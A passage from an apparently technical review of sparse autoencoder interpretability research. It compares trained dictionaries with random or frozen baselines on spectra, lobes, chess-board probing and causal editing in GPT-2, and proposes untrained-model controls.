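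Lobes can form with far less change in direction. A latent that starts at right angles to a text-type axis can reach a cosine of 0.05 with that axis and still have a cosine of 0.999 with its starting direction. If thousands of latents shift this slightly in a coordinated way, the dictionary can have detectable lobes even though each direction looks almost unchanged. Lazy training is therefore compatible with large-scale structure, but that structure could then be a faint pattern on top of mostly random directions.

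The spectrum would also reflect both the starting directions and what the SAE learned. Suppose the learned part alone had the fitted spectrum of Gemma-2-2b's layer 12, where the first eigenvalue is 8.7 times the hundredth. Combining it with evenly spread starting directions in these proportions would lower that ratio to about 5.4. A covariance-based start would have the opposite effect, because the dictionary would have roughly the activations' spectrum before training. Researchers who compare slopes between SAEs therefore need to know how the directions started and how far they moved.

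The direct evidence for lazy training covers only the first tenth of one SAE's training, and the reappearance of latents across seeds shows that many directions eventually move much further. If two latents from unrelated random starts reach a cosine of 0.7, the learned part they share typically makes up at least 70% of each direction's squared length, so each latent's cosine with its own start is at most √0.3, or about 0.55. In nearly every run, more than half of the latents in the TopK dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b reached a cosine of 0.7 across seeds. Those SAEs were narrower than the ones Korznikov and colleagues trained, so their latents may have moved by a different amount, but lazy training cannot describe all finished dictionaries.

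### Tests that trained dictionaries pass

The detailed results in *Sanity Checks* favour full training in most comparisons. Using three seeds per SAE, Korznikov and colleagues found that fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than frozen versions in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. When probing used five latents instead of one, the best frozen baseline scored 3% to 8% lower than the trained SAE, so several trained latents together carry noticeably more information about a concept than several random ones.

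Tests with a known answer show larger differences. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers that predict chess moves. The researchers knew the true state of the board, so they could check whether latents represent it. The best SAEs for the trained transformer scored 0.48 on how well individual latents identify board properties, compared with 0.11 for those trained on a random transformer. When the researchers used sets of reliable latents to reconstruct the board, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01.

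Heap and colleagues point out that in language, unlike in chess, a meaningful concept often corresponds to a rare word. A random network can pass such a word on to later layers, and an SAE can then find a readable latent for it. In chess, the position of the pieces depends on the whole sequence of moves, so a network has to compute it. The chess result suggests that untrained-model controls are more informative when they test for a property that is not visible in individual tokens.

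Frozen decoders also fail in some tests. Makelov and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". They tried to control which name the model chose by editing a few latents. An SAE with its decoder frozen at random directions did markedly worse than trained ones. Precise control with few edits apparently requires directions that match the ones the model uses, whereas probing can succeed with any latent that correlates with a concept.

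These tests show that learning affects which latents a dictionary contains and what researchers can do with them, but none measures how the latents are arranged. A trained dictionary could represent the chessboard far better than a random one even if both had the same spectrum and equally clear lobes.

### The missing measurements

No one appears to have published a test of lobes, parallelograms or the spectrum on dictionaries from an untrained language model. The closest result on the spectrum concerns activations. Paquette and colleagues found that these have nearly power-law spectra in networks with random weights as well as in trained ones. A falling spectrum could therefore appear in an untrained model's dictionary too, although its slope might differ.

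The spectrum would be easiest to test. EleutherAI's SmolLM2-135M dictionaries are public, and calculating the eigenvalues requires only their decoder matrices. Researchers could compare the slopes and participation ratios of the trained and untrained versions at all ten layers in a few minutes. Testing for lobes would also require running both models on the same text to record which latents fire. Researchers could then exclude dead latents, which was not possible in the leverage comparison.

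The kind of randomisation matters for such a test. Heap and colleagues found that models with weights redrawn at the trained scale resembled the trained model more closely than the same model at initialisation did. The scale of the weights affects how strongly each layer adds context to the current token, so it could also affect how clearly code and prose separate. Testing several kinds of random model would show whether a weak or missing lobe was due to the absence of learning or only to the scale of the weights.

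Artificial data could isolate the SAE's contribution to the structure. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 independent features with random directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four types of SAE they trained explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. The true directions had no clusters and only the small unevenness expected by chance. If the SAEs' dictionaries had a steeper spectrum or tighter neighbourhoods than the true directions, SAE training would have created the difference.
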